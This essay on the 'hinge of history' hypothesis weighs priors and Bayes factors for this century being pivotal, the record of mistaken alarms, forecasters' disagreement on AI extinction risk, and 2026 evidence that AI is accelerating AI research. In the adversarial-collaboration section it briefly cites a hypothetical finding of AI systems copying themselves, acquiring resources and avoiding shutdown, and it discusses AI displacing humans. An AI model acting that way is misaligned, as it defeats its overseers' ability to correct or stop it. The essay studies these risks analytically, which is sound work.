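If humanity lasts for billions of years, people today are among the very first, which makes it more plausible that they have unusual influence. But one commenter on MacAskill's essay objected that this replaces one coincidence with another, because a random member of a vast population would be very unlikely to live near the start. Perhaps the future is short, or early people have less influence than they seem to.

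Ord denied that his prior assumes we live early in human history. The prior matches a rule from the astrophysicist Richard Gott, which gives a person an x% chance of being in the first x% of all people who will ever live. About 100 billion people have lived so far, so the rule implies an even chance that fewer than 100 billion will follow. It also implies a chance of about 1 in 10 trillion that the total will reach a trillion trillion.

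Ord's 1 in 20 is therefore not a prior for HH, because HH requires a vast future, which is extremely unlikely on the same assumptions. Ord argued in defence that such futures still matter because they would contain so many people. A future ten times larger is about ten times less likely, but it contains ten times as many lives. Each tenfold step therefore adds the same amount to the expected number of future people, and the total has no limit. Ord was unsure what to make of this and said that it might be brittle. If one were certain that the population could not exceed some maximum, even an enormous one, the expected number would be much smaller.

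Shulman gave other reasons to expect the most influential time to be early. When fewer people are alive, each has a larger share of the total influence. A lock-in might be as likely in an age of travel between galaxies as in an age of settling the solar system, but the later age would have billions of times as many people, so each person's resources would have far less effect on the outcome. A lock-in is also likely to have happened before that later age. If the yearly chance of extinction or lock-in stayed at 1 in 1,000, one or the other would almost certainly happen long before a million years had passed.

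MacAskill called these powerful arguments and said he should have included them. But a small population is no advantage if its members can't affect the long run. If people won't understand how to influence the distant future until they have computers the size of solar systems, the most influential people will live then, however large the population is.

Shulman also proposed testing priors against the past. A uniform prior spreads the important moments of a very long history evenly across it, so very few should fall near the beginning. Yet humans reached the Moon within their first million years, and farming led to the modern world within 10,000 years. If humanity lasts a billion years, a uniform prior would have given the first Moon landing only a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming so early. Shulman thought such cases were extreme evidence for a less dogmatic prior.

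The point has some force, but something can first happen long before it reaches its peak. Another commenter gave the example that the first year in which anyone is called Steve can come early even if the year with the most Steves comes much later. The same commenter noted that Ord's kind of prior would not have led us to expect these milestones to take so long. MacAskill added that nobody knows how important the milestones are compared with what is still to come.

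Another proposal, from a commenter, was to average over several simple patterns, in which influence stays level, rises, falls or has a single peak. The commenter put the chance that the most influential moment will fall in the next ten centuries at about 1%, then raised it to 2%, an average of 1 in 500 per century, because earlier people can affect later ones but not the reverse. The weights given to the patterns are guesses, but the proposal does not depend on a single pattern being right.

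### How much evidence believers owe

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky framed the question as one about the burden of proof. He claimed a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century. He gave a 2 in 3 chance that by 2100 AI will be able to do essentially all the work that drives science and technology. If that happened, he saw at least an even chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events, and then at least an even chance that whatever replaced them could build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying these estimates gives at least 1 in 6, or about 17%, which is near the lower end of his range.

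Karnofsky began with the case against his own view. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on the definition of "human". If the future is as long as the past, the prior for any one century is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and if civilisation lasts for billions of years, it is below 1 in 10 million. But he thought it reasonable to expect humanity to launch a galactic civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give a 10% chance of this within the next 100. On either assumption, the chance of a launch in any one of those centuries is about 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky said his own estimate was still about 100 times higher, so he had a burden of proof to meet.

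The table applies MacAskill's rough Bayes factor of 100 from 2019 to several of the priors.

| Prior | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, with 100 trillion people to come | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |
| MacAskill's lowest prior in 2019 multiplied by ten, to allow for early centuries | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ord, counting centuries | 1 in 2,000 | 5% |
| Karnofsky | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
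| Ord, counting lives | 1 in 20 | 84% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because they variously concern a person, a century or a decisive event, and the same evidence may not support each claim equally. But they show why Ord said that the whole dispute depends on the choice of prior. MacAskill's final estimate in 2019 was between 0.1% and 1%, which he called made-up and very unstable.

Karnofsky also warned against reasoning too generally. Somebody will presumably live in the most important century, and he distrusts any way of thinking that would reliably lead those people to deny it. This is a good objection to a prior so low that no realistic evidence could overcome it, but a weaker one to low priors in general. If there are 1,000 centuries, a person living in any of them can reasonably start with a prior of 1 in 1,000 that hers is the most important, as long as good enough evidence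 would change her mind.

One can also set a prior for the arrival of AGI without comparing centuries. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year she hears only how much effort researchers have made and that they have not yet built AGI.

If she used Laplace's rule after 64 years of failure, she would put the chance of success in the next year at 1 in 66 and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at 20%. But the same rule would have told her in 1956 to expect success within a year with 50% probability, and within ten years with 91%. Hardly any ambitious research project goes that fast. Davidson therefore lets the chance in the first year be 1/N, where N can be much larger than 2. After n years of failure, on his usual settings, the chance for the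 next year is

1/(N + n)

To choose N, he looked at how long comparable efforts had taken. For instance, 11 ambitious technologies that scientists had set out to develop took a median of 75 years. He thought the evidence weak and settled on a range of 100 to 1,000 for N, with 300 as his central value. That value gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The 64 years without success matter very little, because they lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Anyone who wants a much lower figure would need to have believed from the start that AGI would take many centuries.

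Calendar years may be the wrong unit, since AI research now involves far more people and computing power than it did in 1956. The central estimate rises to 8% if each trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total work researchers have done, and to 15% if it is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used. After weighting these versions and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, Davidson estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with plausible ranges of 1–18% and 5–35%. He deliberately left out all evidence about how capable AI systems were or how fast they were improving.

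Ord had suggested a similar fix to his own prior. He would first estimate how long a particular kind of event might take to have an even chance of happening, then use Laplace's rule only to update on the years that pass without it. This also answers MacAskill's objection that the rule gives the same probability to a lock-in of any values as to a lock-in of specific values, such as fascist ones, because a more specific event would get a longer timescale.

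If Davidson's 20% replaces the 2 in 3 in Karnofsky's calculation, the result falls from 1 in 6 to 1 in 20. That happens to equal Ord's figure, but it depends on Karnofsky's two 50% estimates, which are judgements about what AI would do, not priors. Davidson's estimates are more directly relevant to the first step of the urgency argument, that advanced AI may come soon.

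## How much a record of mistaken claims should count

Someone who has chosen a prior for the hinge of history hypothesis still has to decide how much the arguments for it should raise that prior. Many careful people find those arguments convincing, but MacAskill thinks they should be suspicious of their conviction, because faulty reasoning may explain it better than the truth of the hypothesis does.

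### The fishiness argument

Suppose somebody shuffles a pack of cards and deals all 52 face up. The exact order that appears had about 1 chance in 10^68 of coming up, but nobody who sees it doubts that it did. If the cards instead came out in perfect order, from the two to the ace of clubs and then through each of the other suits, almost everyone would conclude that the dealer hadn't really shuffled. A fair shuffle is just as likely to produce this order as the first, but an unshuffled pack could easily be in perfect order already. No plausible mistake or trick would produce the first order in particular.

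MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" if it is improbable and there is a reasonably plausible alternative explanation for why it seems true. He cites the philosopher Paul Horwich's 1982 work on surprising events. The hinge hypothesis is fishy because people who reason badly about their own times might well conclude that those times are the most influential ever. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* he adds that he would have no such reason for doubt if he had concluded he lived in the 1,047th most influential century.

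How suspicious we should be of someone who concludes that she lives at a pivotal time depends on the prior probability that she does. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 5% chance that her reasoning on such matters is unreliable. Suppose also that unreliable reasoners reach this conclusion one time in ten, and that reliable reasoners reach it if and only if it is true. Her chance of reaching it through bad reasoning is then 0.5%. If the prior is 1 in 100,000, her chance of reaching it through good reasoning is about 0.001%, so bad reasoning is roughly 500 times more likely to be the explanation. If the prior is 1 in 20, her chance of reaching it through good reasoning is almost 5%, and she is more than nine times as likely to be right as wrong.

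Since one person in 200 would be convinced even if the conclusion were false, her being convinced has a Bayes factor of at most about 200, however strong the arguments feel to her.

MacAskill suspects that errors are common, and admits that he and Parfit had a motive to overstate the risk of extinction because they wanted stronger action against it. His 2019 essay lists things that people feared too much, including horse manure, genetically modified crops and many modern drugs. In a footnote he calls these "just anecdotes" and asks for a thorough study of how often people overreact and underreact to new technology. The published chapter omits the anecdotes but still says that people have no good record of judging how important events will be.

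MacAskill also says he dislikes using biases to dismiss an argument outright. He is right to be cautious, because one can name an opposite for most biases. People may exaggerate the importance of their own times, but they also avoid thinking about problems that are frightening or expensive to fix.

MacAskill himself holds a somewhat fishy belief, that people today have more influence than anyone before them. Mogensen points out that this too is improbable if one reasons as a random member of humanity. MacAskill accepts it because of particular facts. For example, an educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, had no modern science, and could not have known how long humanity might last. So specific evidence can overcome fishiness, even when the conclusion flatters one's own generation. Such evidence is harder to find when we compare ourselves with future people, whom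 nobody has observed.

MacAskill also considers the argument that people who seem to live at a pivotal time have more reason than most to suspect they are in a computer simulation. Later generations might simulate their past, and would presumably choose pivotal times more often than others, much as historians study the industrial revolution more than fourth-century Indonesia. MacAskill prefers the explanation that some of the arguments for the present being pivotal are weaker than they look. Carl Shulman replied that the simulation argument should hardly change what people do unless simulations hold most of the value in history, because people at a real hinge would affect vastly more lives than the simulations contain.

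Claiming that the present is one of the ten most influential centuries, rather than the single most influential, only raises the probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The urgency argument is less vulnerable because it does not rank centuries, so anyone who attributes it to bad reasoning has to explain only why people would overrate one technology.

### Chronocentrism

The sociologist Jib Fowles coined the term "chronocentrism" for the habit of overrating one's own times in the journal *Futures* in 1974. Tom Standage, in his history of the telegraph, *The Victorian Internet*, called it a form of egotism, in which people imagine their own generation "on the very cusp of history" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post). The telegraph's admirers in the 1850s were right that it would transform communication but wrong that it would end old hostilities between nations.

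Bellemare's *Chronocentrism* applies that label to Francis Fukuyama, who wrote that liberal democracy is the endpoint of history, and to Jeremy Rifkin, who forecast in 1995 that jobs had begun a steady and inevitable decline. Thirty years later, American employers had about 40 million more people on their payrolls. Rifkin was wrong about those decades, but two famous books, like one speech by Li Si, are a poor sample of such claims.

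The column in The Jerusalem Post uses the word for two different habits: thinking that today's crisis must be the worst ever, and assuming that things have always been as they are now. The first habit leads to false positives, while the second would lead people to miss turning points. Ricardo came close to the second when he expected scarce land to limit growth permanently.

Psychologists have also found people underestimating future change. Seavey (2026), in *End-of-History Illusion and the Age of Crisis*, uses one such result to help explain why the present always seems to be a turning point. In a 2013 study, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked more than 19,000 people how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed over the past ten years, or would change over the next ten. At every age, people expected less change than people ten years older reported. The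 study concerns people's own lives, so its result may not apply to history. If it does, it helps explain why Michelson thought the big changes in physics were over, but it does not explain why people would wrongly expect AI to transform everything.

Surveys show that belief in an approaching end is common. The Pew Research Center found in 2022 that 39% of American adults thought humanity was living in the end times. In a 2012 Ipsos poll of about 16,000 people in 21 countries, 14% expected the world to end in their lifetime, ranging from 6% in France to 22% in the United States. Because so many people believe this in an ordinary year, the fact that millions think the end is near is almost no evidence that it is (a Bayes factor of about 1). But many of them hold the belief for religious reasons, so the polls are a poor guide to how often people with a technical argument are wrong. Opinion polling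 also began only in the 1930s, so it can't show how common such beliefs were in earlier centuries.

### Testing the Bayes factor of 100

MacAskill gets his rough Bayes factor of 100 by dividing the probability that people living at the hinge would see apparent evidence of it (about 1) by the probability that people living at other times would (0.01). The 0.01 would be reasonable if people in just one of the past hundred centuries had had strong apparent evidence that they lived at the hinge. With this factor, the evidence raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to at most about 1 in 1,000.

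The probability of 1 looks too high for turning points in general, because Smith, Malthus and Ricardo failed to recognize one. It is more reasonable for MacAskill's hypothesis, because a time could hardly be the most influential by his measure if the people living then had no idea of its importance.

The 0.01 looks too low given the list of momentous times that *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* offers to support it. By the traditional dates, Moses lived in the thirteenth century BC, the Buddha around the fifth century BC, Jesus in the first century AD and Muhammad in the seventh. The Reformation began in the sixteenth century, the industrial revolution began in the eighteenth, and the world wars came in the twentieth. These account for seven centuries out of a hundred, even without the rest of the colonial period, which is also on the list. At that rate the Bayes factor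 is only 14, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 7,000.

All seven also fall within the last 33 centuries or so, for which historians have much better records. Seven out of 33 centuries would bring the Bayes factor below 5. But MacAskill was guessing which times might have looked like the hinge to people "had they thought about it". He did not check how many of them believed it.

There is also good reason to think the Bayes factor is higher. The evidence about AI is more specific than a general sense that something momentous is happening. Companies are trying to build machines that outdo people at all intellectual work, and some of the researchers involved think the result could kill everyone. A follower of the Buddha might have thought the Buddha's teaching was the most important event in history without any such evidence. Probably no century before 1945 offered good evidence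 that a human invention could soon end humanity. If such evidence turns up in only 1 ordinary century in 1,000, the Bayes factor could be as high as 1,000.

Counting centuries cannot establish a rate that low. If none of the past hundred had such evidence, Laplace's rule would still give the next one a 1 in 102 chance of having it. Justifying a Bayes factor of 1,000 therefore requires an argument for why the evidence would rarely mislead.

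Narrower evidence is also less likely to appear if the hypothesis is true, because a hinge might instead involve an engineered plague, a world government or something nobody has thought of. Suppose evidence about AI would appear in 1 hinge in 10 and in 1 ordinary century in 1,000. The Bayes factor is then 100 again. One can always describe the present so precisely that no other century fits, for example by mentioning smartphones, but that alone doesn't show that the present is a hinge.

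The table shows the probability that results from each combination of prior and Bayes factor.

| Prior | Bayes factor of 3 | Bayes factor of 100 | Bayes factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.15% | 4.8% | 33% |
| 1 in 20 | 14% | 84% | 98% |

The factor of 3 is the strength of the medical trial to which MacAskill compared the informal arguments for the hypothesis.

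The three priors are for different propositions. The first is MacAskill's prior for this being the most influential century of a very long future. The other two are Ord's priors for a decisive event this century, counting first by centuries and then by lives. The same evidence may also have different Bayes factors in different rows. Rapid progress in AI makes a decisive event more likely, but it is weaker evidence that people in later centuries will have worse opportunities than people now.

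A record of mistaken claims affects the Bayes factor because it shows how often people see apparent evidence of a hinge when there isn't one. If such mistakes were twice as common as MacAskill guessed, the Bayes factor would fall from 100 to 50. That would lower the bottom row from 84% to 72% and the top row from 0.1% to 0.05%. The record would turn a believer into a sceptic only if it showed that mistakes were many times more common than people had assumed.

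### Lists of failed fears

Critics of AI safety often use the record much more crudely. In April 2024 Scott Alexander wrote about an online thread in which someone argued that AI would be safe because people had once feared coffee and coffee had turned out to be safe. He compared this to arguing that AI must be a kind of fish because somebody was once wrong to deny that halibut are fish.

Alexander's main reply was that one can just as easily list dangers that people feared too little, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin. Even the coffee example was doubtful, because rulers had worried that people would plot revolution in coffee houses, and people who met there did help bring about revolutions in England and France.

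He then looked for a better version of the argument. One unfounded fear might show that fears can be mistaken, but that refutes only people who are completely certain. It might remind readers of many similar cases, but then someone has to show that needless panics outnumber neglected warnings. Or it might be one small piece of a larger case, and then its value depends on how the speaker found it. Suppose someone arguing that Russia will beat Ukraine points out that Russia has good tanks. If they searched a hundred aspects of the war for one that favoured Russia, it is no surprise that they found one.

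Alexander admitted that people on his own side argue the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had liked this example as a warning against calling superintelligence impossible. But it too is a single case of somebody being wrong about something else, a weakness he had not noticed when he agreed with the conclusion.

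His point about isolated cases is correct. Suppose nobody knows whether 90% or 10% of fears about new technology prove false. A writer who goes looking for a false one will find it in either case, so the example has a Bayes factor of 1. If she instead draws one fear at random from a complete list and it proves false, the Bayes factor is 9 in favour of the higher figure. If she draws ten at random and nine prove false, it is about 43 million. Ten randomly chosen cases would therefore be better evidence of how often such fears prove false than a thousand picked to make a point.

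This suggests a much better argument than the one about coffee. A critic with a fair sample could show that, say, nine in ten warnings of a certain kind had been false, and propose a starting probability of 1 in 10 that the next one is true. The halibut comparison does not apply to this argument, because the sample consists of relevant cases. Alexander doubted that even one fairly chosen case would mean much, since people have so much other evidence about what is dangerous. They do have that evidence about coffee, which billions of people have drunk. But nobody has observed what happens after people build a superintelligence, and experts disagree about the arguments, so past warnings should count for more in judging its danger.

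To get a fair sample, investigators would have to decide which claims to include before checking how they turned out. They might take every claim that the present was pivotal from certain newspapers and journals in randomly chosen years. They would need to grade each claim separately on its date, size of effect and direction, and note whether a warning had led people to prevent the danger. They would also need to record turning points that nobody announced and quiet years in which nobody announced one. No such count seems to exist, though MacAskill asked for something like it in 2019.

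### Why remembered quotations mislead

Without a proper count, people rely on the claims they remember. Suppose that, of 1,000 scientists who comment on the future of their fields, 900 are cautious, 70 make bold claims that prove false, and 30 make bold claims that prove true. Later writers repeat half of the bold false claims because they are funny, a tenth of the bold true ones because they now sound obvious, and none of the cautious remarks. Readers then know of 35 failures and 3 successes, and conclude that bold claims fail 92% of the time. The real figure is 70%, and 90% of the scientists made no bold claim.

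Some of the remembered failures are not genuine, such as the saying about physics attributed to Kelvin, which has no source in anything he wrote. Selection can also work the other way. People who admire inventors collect stories about experts who wrongly said that something could not be done, and these stories make visionaries look more reliable than doubters. A sceptic about AI and an enthusiast could each compile a long, accurate list of quotations and form opposite impressions of how often bold forecasts come true.

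### Choosing a reference class

Even a fair count of past claims could support almost any base rate for warnings about AI, depending on which cases it included. Diplomats' labels were a poor guide to history, since only 2% of the cables they flagged entered the official record. But of the 32 supposed false alarms that Hansen and Tickner could reach a verdict on, 28 were real risks. The founders of AI missed nearly all their deadlines, but Todd's review found that almost everyone had recently underestimated AI progress.

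Past claims that more closely resemble the current one are more relevant, but there are fewer of them. By Laplace's rule, if three similar claims have all proved false, the next has a 1 in 5 chance of being true. After 300 false claims, the chance is 1 in 302. A critic can reach 300 by including fears about trains, bicycles and coffee, but those are mostly unlike a warning from the people building a technology that it could kill everyone. There may be fewer than ten warnings of that kind, and if any warning of extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to count it.

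The best reference classes group claims that share whatever made the earlier ones right or wrong. Ehrlich and Ricardo both had a sound account of how a fixed resource limits growth, but both underestimated invention. Their record is quite relevant to the claim that AI progress must stop when some resource runs out, and less relevant to the claim that AI will be dangerous if it succeeds.

Doubt about the choice of class also makes very low probabilities hard to defend. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the right class implies a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, but thinks there is a 10% chance that a better class implies 1 in 5. Her overall probability is

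0.9 × 1/1,000 + 0.1 × 1/5 ≈ 2.1%

which is about 20 times the figure she thought probably right. She could reasonably say 0.1% only if she was almost sure that she had chosen the correct comparison. The same doubt restrains people at the other extreme, since someone whose favourite class implies near-certain doom should also give some weight to classes in which most such warnings failed.

### Two groups with different base rates

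A project in April and May 2023 showed how much of the disagreement about AI depends on such choices. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were sceptical of the danger and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all of them had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project, or others in the effective altruism community had recommended most of them.

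This kind of project is called an adversarial collaboration, because people who disagree work together to find out why. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on an online forum and joined video calls where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

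| | Sceptics (median) | Concerned (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| A severe outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

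The organisers chose people who disagreed, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% does not show how much experts in general disagree. It matters more that so much discussion barely reduced the gap. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because of the political response to AI, which had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Moving a sceptic from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence with a Bayes factor of about 200.

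The groups nearly agreed that powerful AI would arrive this century. They were also fairly close on the long-run risk of a severe outcome, which included extinction, the loss of half the population, or a steep fall in well-being. So many sceptics expected great danger eventually, but thought it would take centuries to develop.

Base rates were one source of the disagreement about 2100. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence but disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The sceptics started from humanity's long survival and how slowly the world usually changes, so rapid extinction seemed extraordinary to them. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals after humans reached most continents. To them, the extraordinary claim was that people would keep living safely beside something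 much more intelligent.

Both comparisons have some merit, but neither fits well. Humanity survived for hundreds of thousands of years without any machine that could outthink it. The large mammals died out because of a species whose evolution they did not control, whereas people are designing AI and can study it first. One concerned participant did lower their forecast after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans appeared. Some concerned participants thought that AI would change the world too much for base rates to be useful, but one of them argued that "different reference classes point to different priors", and that this should cast doubt on extremely confident starting points.

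The sceptics also thought that many things would have to go wrong before humanity died out, whereas the concerned group thought that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose that extinction requires five separate failures, each with a 1 in 4 chance. The probability of extinction is then about 0.1%, close to the sceptics' median. If survival instead requires five separate successes, each with a 95% chance, the probability of extinction is about 23%, close to where the concerned group started. These numbers are invented, but two people could each make five moderate-looking judgements and end up more than two hundredfold apart in this way. Asking each group to estimate the risk both ways would be a useful check.

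Rosenberg and colleagues looked for events before 2030 that would reduce the disagreement between the groups. The best candidate was a finding by METR or a similar organisation that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and would raise their probability of catastrophe to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance, and would lower their probability of catastrophe from 25% to about 23% if it did not happen. For a typical pair, learning whether it happened would remove only about 5% of the disagreement.

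Some of the most informative events involved other people changing their minds. For the sceptics, the most informative short-term question was whether superforecasters would become worried. The concerned group would have become much less worried if at least three of five named alignment researchers, Christiano among them, halved their estimates, but the median sceptic would have learned nothing from that. Participants probably assumed that people they trusted would change their minds only for good reasons.

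This makes those people's records more relevant than Kelvin's or Ehrlich's. Superforecasters have recently underestimated AI progress by more than AI specialists have, which is a reason to trust them less about when powerful systems will arrive. It is a weaker reason to distrust their 0.12% estimate, because that also depends on whether such systems would have the goal of killing everyone, whether they could do it, and how people would respond, and nobody has a forecasting record on those questions yet.

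## Whether the evidence about AI differs from what earlier claimants had

People who claim that the present is pivotal usually have some reason to think their case is different. Ricardo had a good theory of every economy that had existed until then, Snow knew that governments were building more bombs every year, and Ehrlich had accurate population figures. People who worry about AI also have reasons, but that proves little unless their evidence is better than what earlier claimants had.

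The same three questions apply to old and new claims: whether anyone has measured what the claim depends on, whether anyone has used the claim to make a prediction that could easily have failed, and whether people who gain nothing from the claim accept it. The table covers the first two for four earlier warnings.

| Warning | What people had measured | Prediction and result |
|---|---|---|
| Franck Report, 1945 | How long it took to build an atomic bomb | A rival bomb in three or four years: correct |
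| Snow, 1960 | The number of bombs, but not the chance of one going off | An explosion within ten years: wrong |
| Ehrlich, 1968 | Population growth, but not how much more food farmers could grow | Mass famine and a rising death rate: wrong |
| Molina and Rowland, 1974 | How readily chlorine destroys ozone | A thinner ozone layer: correct |

Snow and Ehrlich each had data on only some of the things their forecasts depended on. Asking disinterested people might not have exposed Ehrlich's mistake, since many scientists with nothing to gain shared his fears. With AI, too, one has to check which part of the argument the measurements support.

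### The growth argument

One argument that the present is unusual does not mention AI at all. The economist Robin Hanson made it in 2009, and Karnofsky developed it in a 2021 essay, *This Can't Go On*. The world economy now grows by at least 2% in most years. If it grew by 2% a year for another 10,000 years, it would become larger by a factor of

1.02^10,000 ≈ 10^86

If growth continued at today's rate for 10,000 years, each of the roughly 10^67 atoms in the galaxy would have to support about 10^19 economies the size of today's. Even if the galaxy has a thousand times more atoms than that, each would have to support about 10^16. Better ideas can produce growth without more material, but it is hard to see how one atom could support even a single world economy. Growth must therefore slow down well within 10,000 years.

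Growth at this rate must also have started recently. If the world economy had grown 2% a year for the past thousand years, its annual output at the start would have been around $300,000 in today's money, which is far too low to be plausible.

This argument weakens the case for a very low prior on the hinge of history hypothesis. If civilisation lasts a billion years, it will contain 10 million centuries, and at most about 100 of them can have growth like today's. If the most influential century has to be one of those, the prior for this century rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 100. But nothing in the argument shows that it has to be. Fast growth makes a century unusual, but somebody might still make the decisive choice in a slow-growing one.

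MacAskill also cautions that the argument applies equally to any time in the next few thousand years, so it is no reason to think that this decade matters more than one in the 2300s. Somebody living in the year 4000 could make the same argument if growth had continued until then.

One version of the argument does apply to this decade. In a March 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, MacAskill argued that AI is going from a tiny fraction of the economy to quite a large one, which can happen only once. Investment cannot keep multiplying after that, so the next five to ten years should bring unusually fast progress.

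Revenue figures give an idea of how soon the limit would come. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about $100 billion a year. If that grew 8-fold every year, it would exceed world output in about three and a half years. Even at the 2024 rate, it would take only six. So growth this fast must end by about 2032. This calculation doesn't show whether it would end because AI had taken over much of the economy or because customers had stopped buying more long before that.

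### Pretraining loss

The clearest recent measurement of AI progress comes from OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives figures for how well the company's models predict text after only their initial training. Pachocki wrote that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. This stage is called pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to score the model's predictions on a text it has not seen. If the text contains "I really like chocolate", researchers look up the probability the model assigned to "chocolate" after "I really like". They do this for every token in the text, take the negative logarithm of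 each probability, and average the results. The average is called the *log-perplexity*, or pretraining loss, and a lower figure means better prediction.

OpenAI used text from its own codebase. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the last column converts each into the typical probability a model gives the right token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
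|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for METR, uses data on 13 models and finds that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

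This is good evidence about speed, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes several problems with it. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more useful. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining, which the loss does not measure. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so if nobody corrected for the change, progress before 2026 may look slower than it was and the later acceleration may look larger. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

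The loss is also a poor guide to what a model will be able to do. As Yudkowsky remarked, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's own forecast, that an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, runs little risk of being proved wrong, because "conceivably" allows for almost any outcome.

METR's trend in task length is a better example of a risky prediction. METR times how long people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates how long a task can be before an AI system fails at it more than half the time. It originally estimated that this length was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. Anyone who expected AI progress to stall could have bet against that trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's update in early 2026, puts the new rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling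 roughly every three and a half months. METR had mentioned such a rate as a possibility, but based it on only six data points. The published trend therefore turned out to be wrong because progress was faster than it predicted.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Good's intelligence explosion requires AI to improve AI, and people can now partly measure how much it does so. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Tom's Hardware describes a test in which Anthropic asks each new model to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and by April 2026 a newer model, Mythos Preview, made it run about 52 times as fast.

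Results like these are still far from showing that AI speeds up the whole research process, so a small METR team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from August to October 2026. They looked at internal data on performance, staff and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises their finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the reason, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

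The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

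METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, calculated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. A simplified version of the calculation goes as follows. Models improve because developers use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each used to add one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four and computing power still adds one, algorithms must add three. But researchers need computing power for their experiments too. If labour and experiments matter equally, then

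algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling algorithmic progress without extra experiments therefore takes nine times as much labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the figure at four to nine times for the start of the acceleration and perhaps ten now, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve. But if the overall speed-up is only 1.4 times, the same calculation gives about three.

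Anthropic has told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread by the blogger nostalgebraist that began in 2024, offers another explanation of the same data. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason through problems before answering. Anthropic's models did not speed up in this way until late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the industry's best models have not sped up twice. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of reasoning training a year later.

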